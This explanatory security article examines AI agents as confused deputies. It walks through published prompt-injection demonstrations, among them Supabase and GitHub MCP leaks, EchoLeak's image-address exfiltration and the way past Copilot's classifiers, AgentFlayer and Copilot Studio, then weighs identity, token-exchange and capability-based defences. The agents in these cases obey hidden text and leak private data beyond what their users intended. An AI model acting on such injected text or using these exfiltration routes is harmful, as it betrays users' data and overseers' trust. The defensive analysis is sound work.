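The attacker submitted a ticket containing instructions for the agent. When the developer asked the agent to show the latest tickets, it followed those instructions. It opened a private table of integration tokens, which are credentials for connecting to other services, and copied the contents into the ticket as a new message, which the attacker could read by reloading the page.

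The database worked correctly, since the service role had permission for both queries. The task needed only the tickets (T), while the account permitted every action on every table (P). If the agent had used the support worker's role, it might still have followed the hostile instructions, but the database would have blocked it from reading the tokens. The developer could therefore have prevented this leak without changing the model or detecting the hostile text. The narrower role would still have left some risk, because a support worker can read many customers' tickets, and the agent could have copied one customer's messages into another's ticket.

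Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) responded that its MCP server does not bypass row-level security, which remains "fully enforced". It also acknowledged that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. Both statements can be true, because the database enforced its rules but those rules didn't cover the agent's role. A customer can therefore write careful rules that give no protection once an agent connects.

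Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data this way. It had wrapped query results in warnings to the model not to follow commands inside them, and had experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not remove it, and the company concluded that the safest policy was never to connect an agent to live customer data. The post's author had at first wanted to dispute the test's set-up, which no security team would have approved, but many of Supabase's customers have no security team and develop directly on their live databases.

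In its July 2026 instructions, Supabase recommends limiting the server to one project and to read-only access, but the product's settings only partly reflect this advice. The dashboard includes both limits when it generates a connection address. A customer who uses the plain address gets neither, and the agent can then reach every project in the organisation. Customers who register their own application to connect to the server have to grant it write access to every available scope, because Supabase does not yet support narrower scopes there.

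Read-only access would have stopped this attack, since the agent couldn't have written the tokens into the ticket. Willison still sees "enormous risk" in giving an agent even read-only access to a private database. If the agent also had a tool for fetching web pages, for example, it could send the tokens out in the address of a page it requests.

### Agents that use a developer's account

The service role was plainly too broad for reading tickets, but the problem with the account used in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) is harder to identify. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private, and anyone with an account can normally report an issue in a public one. Invariant Labs' test user had a public repository for a simple game and several private ones. The user connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's MCP server and asked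 Claude to look at the game's open issues.

One issue contained the attacker's instructions. The agent followed them, collected information from the user's private repositories and published it on the public repository in a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Anyone could then read the user's salary, their plan to move to South America and the names of their private projects.

This is pattern B, since the user was allowed to read the private repositories and to publish in the public one. No rule prevented the agent from copying data from a private repository to a public one. Invariant Labs proposes letting an agent work with any repository, but only one per session. Ordinary code can enforce this because each tool call includes the repository's name. The rule would block some legitimate work, such as copying a fix from one project to another. Invariant Labs sells the software that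 enforces it.

In July 2026, researchers at Manifold Security demonstrated a similar attack on Microsoft's Azure DevOps, another service for managing software projects. *Invisible Ink* (2026) describes how they hid text in the description of a pull request. The reviewer's browser didn't display the text, but the reviewer's agent read it and leaked data from other projects. According to Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, the agent used the developer's permissions.

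Someone who can write a pull request in one project could therefore get data from any other project the reviewer can open. *Invisible Ink* reports that Microsoft had built a guardrail but left one route uncovered. Even a careful reviewer wouldn't have noticed the attack, because its text was hidden on the page.

### Leaks through the address of an image

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and Teams chats. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but outsiders can send them email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs used email from outside to extract company data.

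The EchoLeak attack began with an email to an employee. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents. The email's text then led the model to put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker's server.

Aim Labs calls this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to click on anything, but the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. The researchers made retrieval more likely by writing a long email that covered many common office topics.

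Microsoft had several protections in place, and the researchers got past them all. Its classifier for injected prompts missed the email because the instructions seemed meant for the employee. Copilot removed outside links from answers but didn't recognise every way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but these included a Teams service that could fetch content from other addresses. That service passed the browser's request on to the attacker, much as Capital One's firewall had passed a request to the metadata service.

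OpenAI's protection for ChatGPT also trusted a host that outsiders could use to receive data. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, part of a series the company presented in August 2025, describes an attack in which a user uploads a document containing hidden text and asks ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT instead searched the user's connected Google Drive for access keys and put them in an image address. OpenAI checked such addresses before loading the image, but it accepted images in Microsoft's Azure storage service. Any Azure customer can store an image there and log the requests for it, including the data in the address.

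Ravia describes the fault in EchoLeak as an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source lead the model to use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. He compares it to a program with few permissions getting a more privileged program to open protected files for it, which is the confused deputy problem.

The discoverers gave different accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* says organisations could configure Copilot to ignore outside email or could label documents to restrict their use. Ignoring outside email would have blocked this route of attack, but it would also have made Copilot much less useful to anyone who deals with customers.

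Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the flaw was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity and that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack.

### Agents that accept messages from anyone

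In another part of the AgentFlayer series, Zenity Labs attacked an agent that started work whenever an email arrived, whoever had sent it, so no employee had to start it. The researchers built the agent with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, as a replica of a customer service agent that Microsoft had promoted as an example and that belonged to the consulting firm McKinsey.

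The researchers emailed the agent and received the contents of an internal customer file. In another test, they received records from Salesforce, which they had connected to the agent as a stand-in for McKinsey's customer databases. This is closer to pattern A, since the sender was in effect the agent's user and had no right to the records. The reply Zenity Labs shows contained dozens of records, as many as would fit in one email, though it describes the result as the theft of the company's entire customer database. An attacker would presumably have had to repeat the request to get everything from a large company.

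Capsule Security found a similar, later flaw in Copilot Studio, CVE-2026-21520, in which text submitted through a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, could override an agent's instructions. The agent then sent data out by email, according to Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, which adds that security controls detected the leak but did not block it. Microsoft's description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* confirms that an attacker did not need to log in.

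Claw Times reports that Capsule Security told Microsoft about the flaw on November 24, 2025, and that Microsoft patched it on January 15, 2026. The finding became public in April. Claw Times also claims that the patch did not fully stop data from leaking. That claim needs better evidence, because it may be a garbled account of the original test, in which the controls detected the leak but did not block it.

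In both cases, the company could have limited where the agent sends customer data. For example, ordinary code could restrict replies about an account to the email address already on file. Zenity Labs also recommends restricting which email addresses can trigger an agent. That works for an internal agent, but a customer service agent usually has to accept messages from people the company doesn't know.

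### The six demonstrations compared

The AgentFlayer row covers only the attacks on ChatGPT and Copilot Studio.

| Demonstration | Who could supply the text | Whose permissions the agent used | What the attacker could reach | Missing check | Vendor's protection or response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP, May 2025 | Anyone with a GitHub account | The repository owner's | The owner's private repositories | A rule keeping private data out of public repositories | GitHub later scanned for credentials |
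| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Anyone who could email an employee | The employee's | Email, files and chats that Copilot retrieved | Separation of outside text from internal data | Microsoft patched its service |
| Supabase MCP, mid-2025 | A customer with a support ticket | The service role's | Every table in the database | Row-level limits on the agent's role | Supabase added warnings and advised against using live data |
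| AgentFlayer, August 2025 | Anyone who could share a file or send an email | The ChatGPT user's, or those of the agent's own connections | Files in Google Drive, or customer records | A reliable limit on image addresses, or a check on the sender's rights | OpenAI and Microsoft issued patches |
| CVE-2026-21520, April 2026 | Anyone who could submit the form | Those of the agent's own connections | Data available to the agent | A limit on what the agent could email and to whom | Microsoft issued a patch in January 2026 |
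| Azure DevOps MCP, July 2026 | Anyone who could write a pull request | The reviewing developer's | Other projects the developer could open | A barrier between projects | Microsoft's existing guardrail missed this route |

All six agents read text from an outsider and used their access to private data in the same session, and all had a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. The GitHub and Supabase servers each supplied all three parts without the user having to combine tools.

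The data also left through ordinary features: a pull request, a reply to a ticket, an image or an email.

Blocking data from leaving the company wouldn't prevent every kind of harm. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* describes a test in which Zenity got Google's Gemini to show a user the attacker's bank account when the user asked for a customer's. If the user then made a payment to that account, the attacker could profit without any data leaving the company.

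### Are these vulnerabilities?

Researchers and vendors disagree about what to call these findings. Invariant Labs calls its GitHub finding a critical vulnerability but says that it is not a flaw in the server's code and that GitHub can't fix it alone. In *GitHub MCP exploited*, an online discussion of the finding, the commenter losvedir puts more responsibility on the user, arguing that anyone who gives an agent a token should expect it to be able to do whatever the token allows. The commenter adds that GitHub lets users create tokens for a single repository.

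According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn*, some vendors declined to fix the problems Zenity found, saying the agents were working as intended. AWS later said much the same about AgentCorruption. SecurityWeek initially reported that only the ChatGPT and Copilot Studio problems had patches. Google then said that new defences fixed "this type of issue", and Salesforce said it had fixed its specific flaw on July 11, 2025, before the findings became public.

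Official classifications can also differ for similar flaws. CSO Online (2026) reports that Capsule Security found similar flaws in Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, but only the Copilot Studio flaw received a CVE number. Having a CVE number affects who hears about a flaw and who feels responsible for fixing it.

It is more useful to ask who could have prevented each leak with the settings available at the time. Microsoft ran Copilot and its filters, and the default configuration exposed customers to EchoLeak, so it seems fair to call that a vulnerability. The GitHub case is more mixed because a token limited to one repository would have protected the private ones, but wouldn't work for a developer who wants help with all of them.

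Responsibility is also shared in the Supabase case. The developer gave an agent excessive permissions and connected it to live data, but the product made this easy and its narrower settings were optional. The behaviour was "intended" in the sense that each permission worked as designed, but that doesn't mean the customer intended to let a stranger use them in combination.

### What a patch fixes

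Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, says hijacking an agent "is not a vulnerability you can fix", according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. Copilot's later history partly supports him. Microsoft closed the route that EchoLeak used, but in 2026 Varonis published SearchLeak, another way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The Next Web places it in the same class of bug as EchoLeak, although SearchLeak required the user to click once. Microsoft says in *CVE-2026-42824* that it has fully mitigated SearchLeak and that customers don't need to do anything.

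These patches were still worth making because Microsoft could protect all its customers at once, and an attacker now has to find another route. But the agent keeps the same permissions and continues to read text from outsiders, so another route may expose the same data.

Patches also differ in how much they cover. Microsoft fixed Zenity's Copilot Studio attack about two months after the report and paid an $8,000 reward. Zenity Labs concluded from its own tests that the fix worked mainly by recognising injected prompts, and warned that other wording could get past it. Supabase's read-only mode blocks every database write the agent attempts, however the attacker words the request.

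In August 2025, GitHub's MCP server began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for credentials such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). This can stop a key from leaking even if the model has followed the attacker's instructions. It probably wouldn't have stopped Invariant Labs' demonstration, which leaked a salary and a plan to move abroad, because neither looks like a credential.

Several vendors also rely on human approval. Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each tool call by default, but DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* says the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow". Salesforce responded to Capsule Security's finding by requiring confirmation for email actions by default, according to Claw Times. This is probably better than letting the agent send email unsupervised, but most of the paid testers in the Claude Code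 study approved a dangerous action when asked.

### Possibility and frequency

These demonstrations show that the attacks were possible, but they don't measure how often such attacks happen. The researchers chose the set-up, wrote the text and could keep trying until it worked, and their reports don't give a success rate across typical customers. Microsoft and Supabase said they knew of no affected customers, which is some evidence that real attacks were rare, but companies can have trouble recognising this kind of misuse in their logs. In 2025, Google told SecurityWeek that attackers rarely used prompt injection outside research. That was before the Cline attack, and prompt injection may have become more common since.

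Zenity found over 3,000 Copilot Studio agents exposed on the internet according to SecurityWeek, or over 3,500 according to CX Today. These estimates don't show how many agents an attacker could exploit, because an agent that outsiders can contact may have no access to sensitive data, or may have tools that check each request.

Security companies also have a commercial reason to make their findings sound alarming. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses instinctive suspicion of such reports because so many exaggerate, but still calls Zenity's "sobering reading". Microsoft confirmed the behaviour Zenity reported, which is stronger evidence than Zenity's own description.

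The results also depend on the age of the models. Invariant Labs used Claude 4 Opus, and Ravia describes Copilot as running on GPT-4. Newer models resist known injections much better, so the original attack texts might well fail today. Customers can check an agent's permissions without attacking the model, for example by logging in to Supabase with the agent's role and trying to open the table of tokens.

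## Does checking identity more carefully solve the problem?

In the Supabase demonstration, the database correctly identified the account behind each query, but nothing in the query showed that a customer's ticket had prompted it. Many companies respond to such failures by keeping identity-based authorization, which allows a request based on the account or role that makes it, but adding more facts for the system to check. Most of these fixes extend tools that companies already run, so they are easier to adopt than a new design.

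### An identity for each agent

Programs in a company's cloud often share a role, so an intruder who takes over one gets the permissions of all. In December 2026, AWS previewed a feature that gives each agent its own identity using SPIFFE, an open standard for naming running software and proving that the name is genuine. According to 林 (2026), in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, AWS compares the environment where a program is running with an identity template, then issues a short-lived credential if they match.

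The credential can be a signed token, which lasts at most one hour, or a certificate like those that websites use. Certificates last 12 hours by default, and administrators can shorten this to one hour. The preview supports Amazon's container service EKS and two parts of its agent platform, AgentCore Runtime and AgentCore Gateway.

Short-lived credentials are especially useful for agents because an agent can expose stored keys by reading them. Allam (2026), in *How OIDC workload identity works*, points out that an agent looking for a bug may open a configuration file containing a key. The key then becomes part of the model's input, is sent to the model's provider and stays in the session's logs. A token exposed this way does much less harm if it expires in minutes.

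Microsoft's equivalent is Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own entries in Entra, the directory where many companies keep staff accounts. Entra also accepts identities from other clouds. Entra Diff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes in *Workload Identity Federation* (2026) how software in AWS can get a signed token from its AWS account and exchange it for a Microsoft one. Microsoft's *Amazon Web Services Federation* describes an exchange in the other direction, in which AWS accepts SPIFFE certificates in return for its own credentials.

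A separate identity doesn't by itself prevent any of the three patterns of misuse: a user borrowing a stronger agent (A), a third party's text steering an agent (B), or one agent passing on a request without its original limits (C). The payroll database can now distinguish the payroll agent from other software, but it still can't identify which employee wants the answer, whose email the agent has just read, or which other agent passed on the request. McDaniel (2026) explains in *AI Agent Authorization Beyond Authentication* that SPIFFE leaves authorization to other systems. KBY Technologies adds that an agent running under a broad role has all of that role's access, whatever the agent's identity is called. The default role in AgentCorruption would have been just as dangerous if each agent using it had been given its own name.

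Separate identities do make narrow permissions possible, because an administrator can remove one agent's access without breaking another's work. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) argues that a company should also record who is responsible for each agent and what it is for. In the paper's hypothetical example, a team lets a purchasing agent reuse a broad service account, and the agent changes suppliers' bank details while trying to correct some data. If the team had recorded the agent's purpose, someone could have seen beforehand that it didn't need permission to change those details.

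### Telling an engineer from the engineer's agent

Separating identities is harder on a laptop, where a coding agent normally uses the engineer's login. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) demonstrates a way to do it on Macs. Coding agents usually leave their name and a session number in the settings of the programs they start. When a program on the laptop requests AWS credentials, Steele's software reads these details and reports them to an identity server. A feature of macOS 27 lets the server verify that the report came from an unaltered copy of Steele's software. AWS then logs the engineer, the agent and the session.

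A company could use the same information to let an engineer open certain files but refuse the engineer's agent. AWS similarly lets policies for the MCP servers it hosts treat an agent's call differently from the developer's own. The agent can then have fewer permissions than the person whose login it uses, which limits the damage in pattern B. But Steele calls the detection best-effort, because a malicious agent could start a program without the identifying settings. He intends the design more for improving operations than for "locking things down".

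### Carrying the user's identity along

When an agent uses only its own account, a service can't check what the user may do. OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, has an extension for this called token exchange, or RFC 8693. It works as follows:

1. The user logs in, and the agent's software receives a token for that user.
2. When the agent needs another service, its software sends this token to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens. It also proves the agent's own identity, and names the service and the permissions it wants.
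3. The authorization server checks the request against its rules and issues a new token for that service, often with a narrower scope.
4. The service decides what to allow based on the new token.

The new token can name both the user and the agent acting for them, which lets the service check both. If it names only the user, the service can't detect that an agent is involved. HKU SPACE's *Authenticate with Private Key JWT using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* describes Amazon's version, where the agent's platform authenticates itself and swaps the user's token for one that represents the user downstream. In this procedure, only the authorization server can narrow a token, though some other kinds of token let the holder do so.

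Amazon has a related system within its own cloud called trusted identity propagation. In AWS's example of why it is needed, many analysts share a role called BusinessAnalytics. The log records that the role read some data, and someone then has to work out which analyst was using it. With propagation, the role's session also carries "identity context". AWS's *Trusted identity propagation overview* says this includes the person making the request, the service they want to reach and the scope of access. The receiving service uses this context and the person's permissions to decide whether to grant access.

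Identity propagation does not cover every service. According to AWS (2024), services outside the system still authorize requests by role alone, though many of them log the user's identity. An administrator who sees employees' names in those logs might wrongly assume that the service also checked their permissions.

A tool may also never receive the user's identity. AgentCore Gateway passes agents' tool calls to the programs that carry them out. According to Teleport, which sells access controls, the gateway doesn't send those programs the user's identity by default. All users then share the tool's role, with the same drawbacks as a shared service account.

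### Requiring permission from both sides

Once a service can identify both the user and the agent, it can require both to have permission. As before, let P be the set of actions the agent's credentials permit, and U the set of actions the user may take without the agent. The service then allows only

P ∩ U,

the actions in both sets. Nothing in P − U gets through, so a user can't gain permissions by going through the agent. This stops pattern A.

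The rule also lets companies follow AWS's advice that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for", even when employees with different access share the agent. The agent's role can cover everyone's work because the service calculates the overlap separately for each request.

Here is how the rule would handle some requests to an office assistant:

| Request | User permitted? | Agent permitted? | Result |
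|---|---|---|---|
| An employee asks for everyone's salary | No | Yes | Refused |
| An employee asks for a file from their own project | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| An employee asks for their own payslip, from a database they can't open | No | Yes | Refused, although it is legitimate |
| An outsider's email gets the agent to forward a confidential file | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| An outsider's email gets the agent to delete the mailbox | Yes | No | Refused |

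The payslip is a problem because deputies often exist to do things their users can't do directly. At Tymshare, a strict intersection would have protected the billing file but also stopped the compiler from writing its statistics. It would also have made Meta's support assistant useless to people locked out of their accounts. A company can handle such cases with finer permissions, such as one that lets employees read their own payslips through the payroll tool. But then somebody has to write a correct rule for each exception, and the tool has to check whose payslip it returns.

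The intersection doesn't stop the outsider's email from getting a file forwarded, because both sides have permission to forward it. The remaining exposure is (P ∩ U) − T, where T is the set of actions the task needs. A company can reduce it by narrowing P, as with the mailbox deletion, but P must still include everything the agent needs for its ordinary work.

In principle, a third set could close this gap. If W is the set of actions the writer of the text may take, the service could allow only P ∩ U ∩ W. This is essentially Willison's proposal that an agent's permissions should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. But token exchange can't supply W, because a token identifies someone who logged in, and an email or web page reaches the model as data without such a token.

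For pattern C, the intersection has to include every agent's permissions. If the customer service agent may do P₁ and the finance agent may do P₂, the limit should be U ∩ P₁ ∩ P₂. A customer then can't get someone else's invoice, because U still refers to the customer at the second step. RFC 8693 lets a token list earlier agents, but requires services to base access decisions only on the user and the current agent. The limit therefore omits P₁ unless the authorization server applies it when issuing the second token.

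### Amazon's external ID

A customer can also trick a company into acting as a confused deputy against another customer. Suppose a company monitors its customers' cloud accounts, and each customer creates a role in their own AWS account for the company to use. An attacker signs up as a customer and enters another customer's role name in the settings. The company has permission to use that role, so it collects the other customer's data and shows it to the attacker.

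Amazon's remedy is a value called the external ID:

1. The firm assigns each customer a unique identifier, which the customer can't choose.
2. The customer adds a condition to their role, so that AWS lets the firm use the role only if the request includes this identifier.
3. Whenever the firm's software works for a customer, it includes that customer's identifier.

If the attacker now enters the other customer's role name, the firm's software sends the attacker's identifier with it, and AWS refuses the request. The identifier doesn't need to be secret, because the attacker can't make the firm's software send someone else's. Each request now shows which customer the firm is acting for, while the Tymshare compiler had no way to show whom it was acting for.

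Even security products have had flaws of this general kind. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes one in Microsoft Defender for Cloud, which scans customers' cloud accounts for weaknesses. Brandon Evans and Eric Johnson reported the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft rated it critical. Under certain conditions, it let unauthorized outsiders see one customer's security findings.

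An agent that serves several companies can use the same method if ordinary code takes the identifier from the customer's login. If the model fills in the identifier, someone may be able to get it to use a different one. External ID helps against pattern A, and against pattern C where agents from different companies work together. It doesn't help against pattern B, because an assistant that reads a hostile email still sends the correct identifier for its own customer.

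### Tokens for one recipient

MCP's current rules also tie each token to its purpose. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a client connecting to a protected server over the web first sends a request without a token. The server's response identifies where to get one and should also list the required scopes. The client then requests a token from the authorization server, specifying the MCP server it will use. That MCP server must reject any token issued for a different recipient. If a later call needs a wider scope, the server should refuse it and specify the missing scope so that the client can ask the user to grant it.

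Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, illustrates the rule about recipients with an assistant that fetches a presentation from a company's file store. Without the rule, a malicious server that received the assistant's token could use it at another server that trusts the same identity provider. The July 2026 revision also requires clients to check which authorization server sent a response, if the response names one. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* notes that mix-ups between authorization servers are more common with MCP because one client often connects to many servers. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that OAuth systems have used all the concepts behind the revision's authorization changes for years.

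The rules leave out many agents. Authorization is optional in MCP, and a server running on the user's own machine should normally take its credentials from its environment. Many tools for coding agents run this way, so they can start with whatever keys the developer has stored there.

Requesting wider scopes only when needed keeps an agent's initial permissions small, but it gives the model some influence over what it can do. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) quotes Neha Rungta, who directs applied science for AWS's identity services, as saying that an agent should pick its plan but "definitely not its permissions". Under MCP, hostile text could get a model to attempt a deletion, and the user would then see a request for permission to delete. The user might refuse, but human approval did poorly in the Claude Code study.

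### What happens behind the MCP server

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server often has to call another service, such as the storage system behind a file store. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server to pass on the token it received from the client and requires it to use a separate token from the other service's authorization server. MCP's *Security Best Practices* warns that passing on the client's token could bypass the other service's controls and make its logs misleading.

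Dissanayaka calls this rule a direct defence against confused deputies, but that is true only if the new token also reflects the user's permissions. A server that follows the rule but uses its own broad account for every customer is in the same position as the Tymshare compiler. *MCPs identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality* (peteski22, 2025) argues that developers often build such servers. They can't pass on the user's token, and MCP has no standard way to carry the user's identity further, so they store one fixed credential for each running copy of the server. Token exchange could fill this gap, but the company has to set it up at every step.

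### The confused deputy in MCP's own warning

The MCP specification has a section on the confused deputy problem, but it covers a narrower case than the name suggests. It concerns proxy servers, which connect many MCP clients to an outside service while using a single client identity there:

1. A user approves the proxy's access to the outside service. The service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember this.
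2. An attacker registers their own client with the proxy and gets the user to click a link that starts a new approval.
3. The outside service finds the cookie, recognises the proxy and skips the approval screen.
4. The proxy sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for access in the user's name.

The user approved the proxy for one client, and the attacker used that approval for another. As in cross-site request forgery, the browser supplied the user's authorization for a request that someone else had designed. The specification therefore requires the proxy to show its own approval page first, naming the client and where the code will go, and to store each client's approval separately. It also deprecates the automatic registration that the attack uses, but keeps it for compatibility with older systems. AuthZed's *MCP OAuth 2.1 authentication* reports that Obsidian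 Security found a way around the approval step in the payment company Square's MCP server that could have exposed merchants' profiles.

This attack can work without any language model making a mistake, and fixing it doesn't prevent prompt injection. In pattern B, the token can be valid, meant for the right server and within its scope. Dissanayaka notes that a user consents once, while the agent may act hundreds of calls later, and that a valid grant "does not tell you the agent should have wanted" the action.

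### Decisions that depend on earlier actions

Most permission checks evaluate one request at a time, so they miss combinations like Willison's lethal trifecta, where each step may be harmless alone. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, which extends its policy language Cedar to account for such combinations. According to McDaniel, Dogwood decides whether to allow an agent's tool call based partly on the sequence of earlier actions. Invariant Labs' proposal to limit an agent to one repository per session is a simple rule of this kind. Another rule might stop an agent from sending mail outside the company once it has opened both an outsider's message and a confidential file.

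This approach is more promising against pattern B than the other repairs, because a rule can block an action that both the user and the agent may normally take. It also doesn't depend on recognising hostile text, so rewording an attack doesn't help the attacker. But a list of actions doesn't show which text caused them, so the rule about outgoing mail would also block an employee who wants the assistant to read a customer's question, look up the answer in a confidential file and reply.

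A company therefore has to choose between rules that stop the theft and rules that permit the work. It may be able to write narrower rules, such as allowing replies only to the customer whose file the agent opened. Such rules also need a complete history of what every agent involved has done. If one agent reads the email and another sends the message, a check that covers only the second agent's actions will miss the connection.

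### The case for limiting the damage

Even if identity checks can't stop every injection, a company can limit what an attacker gains and for how long. Hartman proposes a broker that holds the real credentials and gives an agent a temporary one for each step. In his example, an agent reads performance data from AWS, queries a database, opens a ticket and notifies staff. Normally it would hold long-lived credentials for all four services. With the broker, it first gets a 60-second token that can read only the performance data. An attacker who steals this token can't use it to reach the database.

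The protection is weaker if the attacker steers the agent instead of stealing its token. The agent can ask the broker for the next credential under its own valid identity, and querying the database is part of its normal job. The broker would also compare the request with the agent's usual behaviour and ask a person to approve riskier actions. These checks may catch an unusual request, but they are less reliable at catching one that resembles ordinary work.

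Earlier incidents suggest that short token lifetimes help when an attack takes days. The attacker in the Drift case used stolen tokens over about ten days, and the intruder at Cline published with an exposed token about two weeks after the suspicious failures ended. Tokens that expired after an hour would have made both attacks much harder, although code running inside Cline's publishing job could still have used the job's access immediately. A one-hour expiry would not have prevented the leak in the Supabase demonstration, because the agent leaked the data while handling a single request.

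Narrow scopes help in both situations because they limit the agent as well as a thief. However, Hartman warns that an agent may hold many credentials that are each suitably narrow but together give it far more access than any single service account would have. An administrator who reviews them one at a time could miss this.

Better logs can help a company end an attack sooner, though they don't prevent one. When a storage area disappears, an entry like Steele's shows whether the engineer or an agent deleted it, and in which session. If the company has kept that session's record, investigators can look up what the agent read before the deletion. That could reveal the hostile text and help them find other agents that read it.

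## How do capability systems prevent a confused deputy?

Tymshare's compiler needed to use its own permission to write statistics and the customer's permission to write debugging output. Capability systems make this possible by requiring a program to present a particular permission each time it acts.

### References that carry permission

Dennis and Van Horn, two MIT researchers, described the idea in their 1966 paper *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. They were designing a hypothetical operating system for computers that ran many people's programs at once. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's history of capability systems, credits them with introducing the word "capability".

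In their design, each computation has a list of capabilities, or C-list. Every entry points to an object, such as a block of memory, and states what the computation may do with it, for example read it but not change it. A program refers to an entry by its position in the list. If it uses a position that has no entry, the system suspends the program and alerts the computation that set it up.

The design also covers services that work for several users, such as a routine that updates a shared database. The service has its own C-list, and callers can start it only at approved points. A caller can pass it one capability from their own C-list, so the service holds that capability as well as its own. Tymshare's compiler needed this arrangement about a decade later.

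### The compiler case with capabilities

In Hardy's capability solution, staff give the compiler a capability to write to the statistics file. A customer who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file. The compiler uses its own capability for the statistics and the customer's for the output, so it doesn't need to handle file names.

A customer who wants to overwrite the billing file would have to pass the compiler a capability for it, which customers don't have. Knowing the file's name is no longer enough. Customers can't overwrite the statistics file for the same reason, but the compiler can still write to it.

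People still refer to files by name, so some program has to turn a name into a capability. In a University of Texas lecture on Hardy's problem, a small launcher does this by opening the debugging file and passing the open file to the compiler. If the launcher runs with only the customer's permissions, its attempt to open the billing file fails before the compiler is involved. The launcher uses ambient authority, but this is fairly safe because it acts for only one party.

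### How a program comes to hold a reference

Most capability systems follow the object-capability model. Programs and resources are both objects, and an object can affect another only by sending a message along a reference it holds. It can come to hold a reference in four ways:

- **Initial conditions:** it held the reference when the system started.
- **Creation:** it created the other object, and is at first the only one with a reference to it.
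- **Endowment:** its creator gave it the reference when creating it.
- **Introduction:** an object with references to both sends one of them a reference to the other.

Under these rules, a customer's program that didn't start with a reference to the billing file can get one only from a program that already has one. A reviewer can therefore focus on the programs that hold a reference and what they pass on.

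### Handing on less, and taking it back

Attenuation means passing on a capability with fewer rights than the holder has. Dennis and Van Horn included an instruction for this called "grant". A program that may read, change and run a block of memory can grant another program just the right to run it. No program can grant a right it lacks. They intended the instruction partly for debugging, so that a programmer could run faulty code without letting it damage other files.

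An object placed between a program and a resource can also attenuate the program's access. It might pass on requests to read a mailbox but refuse requests to delete anything. Because the object is a program, it can enforce limits that a fixed list of rights can't express, such as a maximum of ten messages a day.

Miller and colleagues explain how the same technique makes access revocable. Suppose an object, Alice, wants to let another object, Bob, use a third, Carol, but may later want to stop him. Alice creates a forwarder with two parts, F and R, then gives Bob F and keeps R. Bob's messages go through F and R to Carol. When Alice tells R to stop, R drops its reference to Carol, and messages sent through F no longer reach her. If Bob has shared F with Ted, Ted loses access too.

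Alice has to plan for this, though. If she gives Bob a direct reference to Carol, she can't put a forwarder in between later.

### *Capability Myths Demolished*

Miller and colleagues wrote their 2003 paper to answer three common claims about capabilities.

One misconception was that capabilities and access lists are equivalent. Textbooks often show permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. An access list stores one column and a capability list stores one row, so the two seem to hold the same information. Miller and colleagues reply that the table shows permissions at one moment but not how they change or how programs refer to resources. An access-list system needs separate names for its resources, so a program can name a file that it, or whoever supplied the name, has no right to use. A capability avoids this problem because it is both the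 name and the permission.

Capability systems can also divide permissions more finely. Access-list systems usually give permissions to user accounts, because updating the lists every time a program starts would be impractical. In a capability system, each running copy of a program can have its own permissions, so two copies of the compiler working for different customers can have different ones.

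Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved a version of this difference for a small programming language with two sets of rules. Under access control, the system checks a program's rights when the program writes to a location. Under the capability rules, the program can't obtain a reference for writing to a location it has no right to change. Both stop a program from writing beyond its own rights, but the capability rules also block some programs that access control allows, and only they stop the attack on the compiler.

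The claim about confinement, that capability systems can't keep permissions from spreading, rested largely on an argument that Boebert published in 1984. It concerns a system with a secret level and a public level, where nobody may read from a higher level or write to a lower one. Alice works at the public level and has a capability to write to a public file. She stores that capability in the file itself. Bob, who works at the secret level, may read public files, so he can get the capability and use it to copy secrets into the file.

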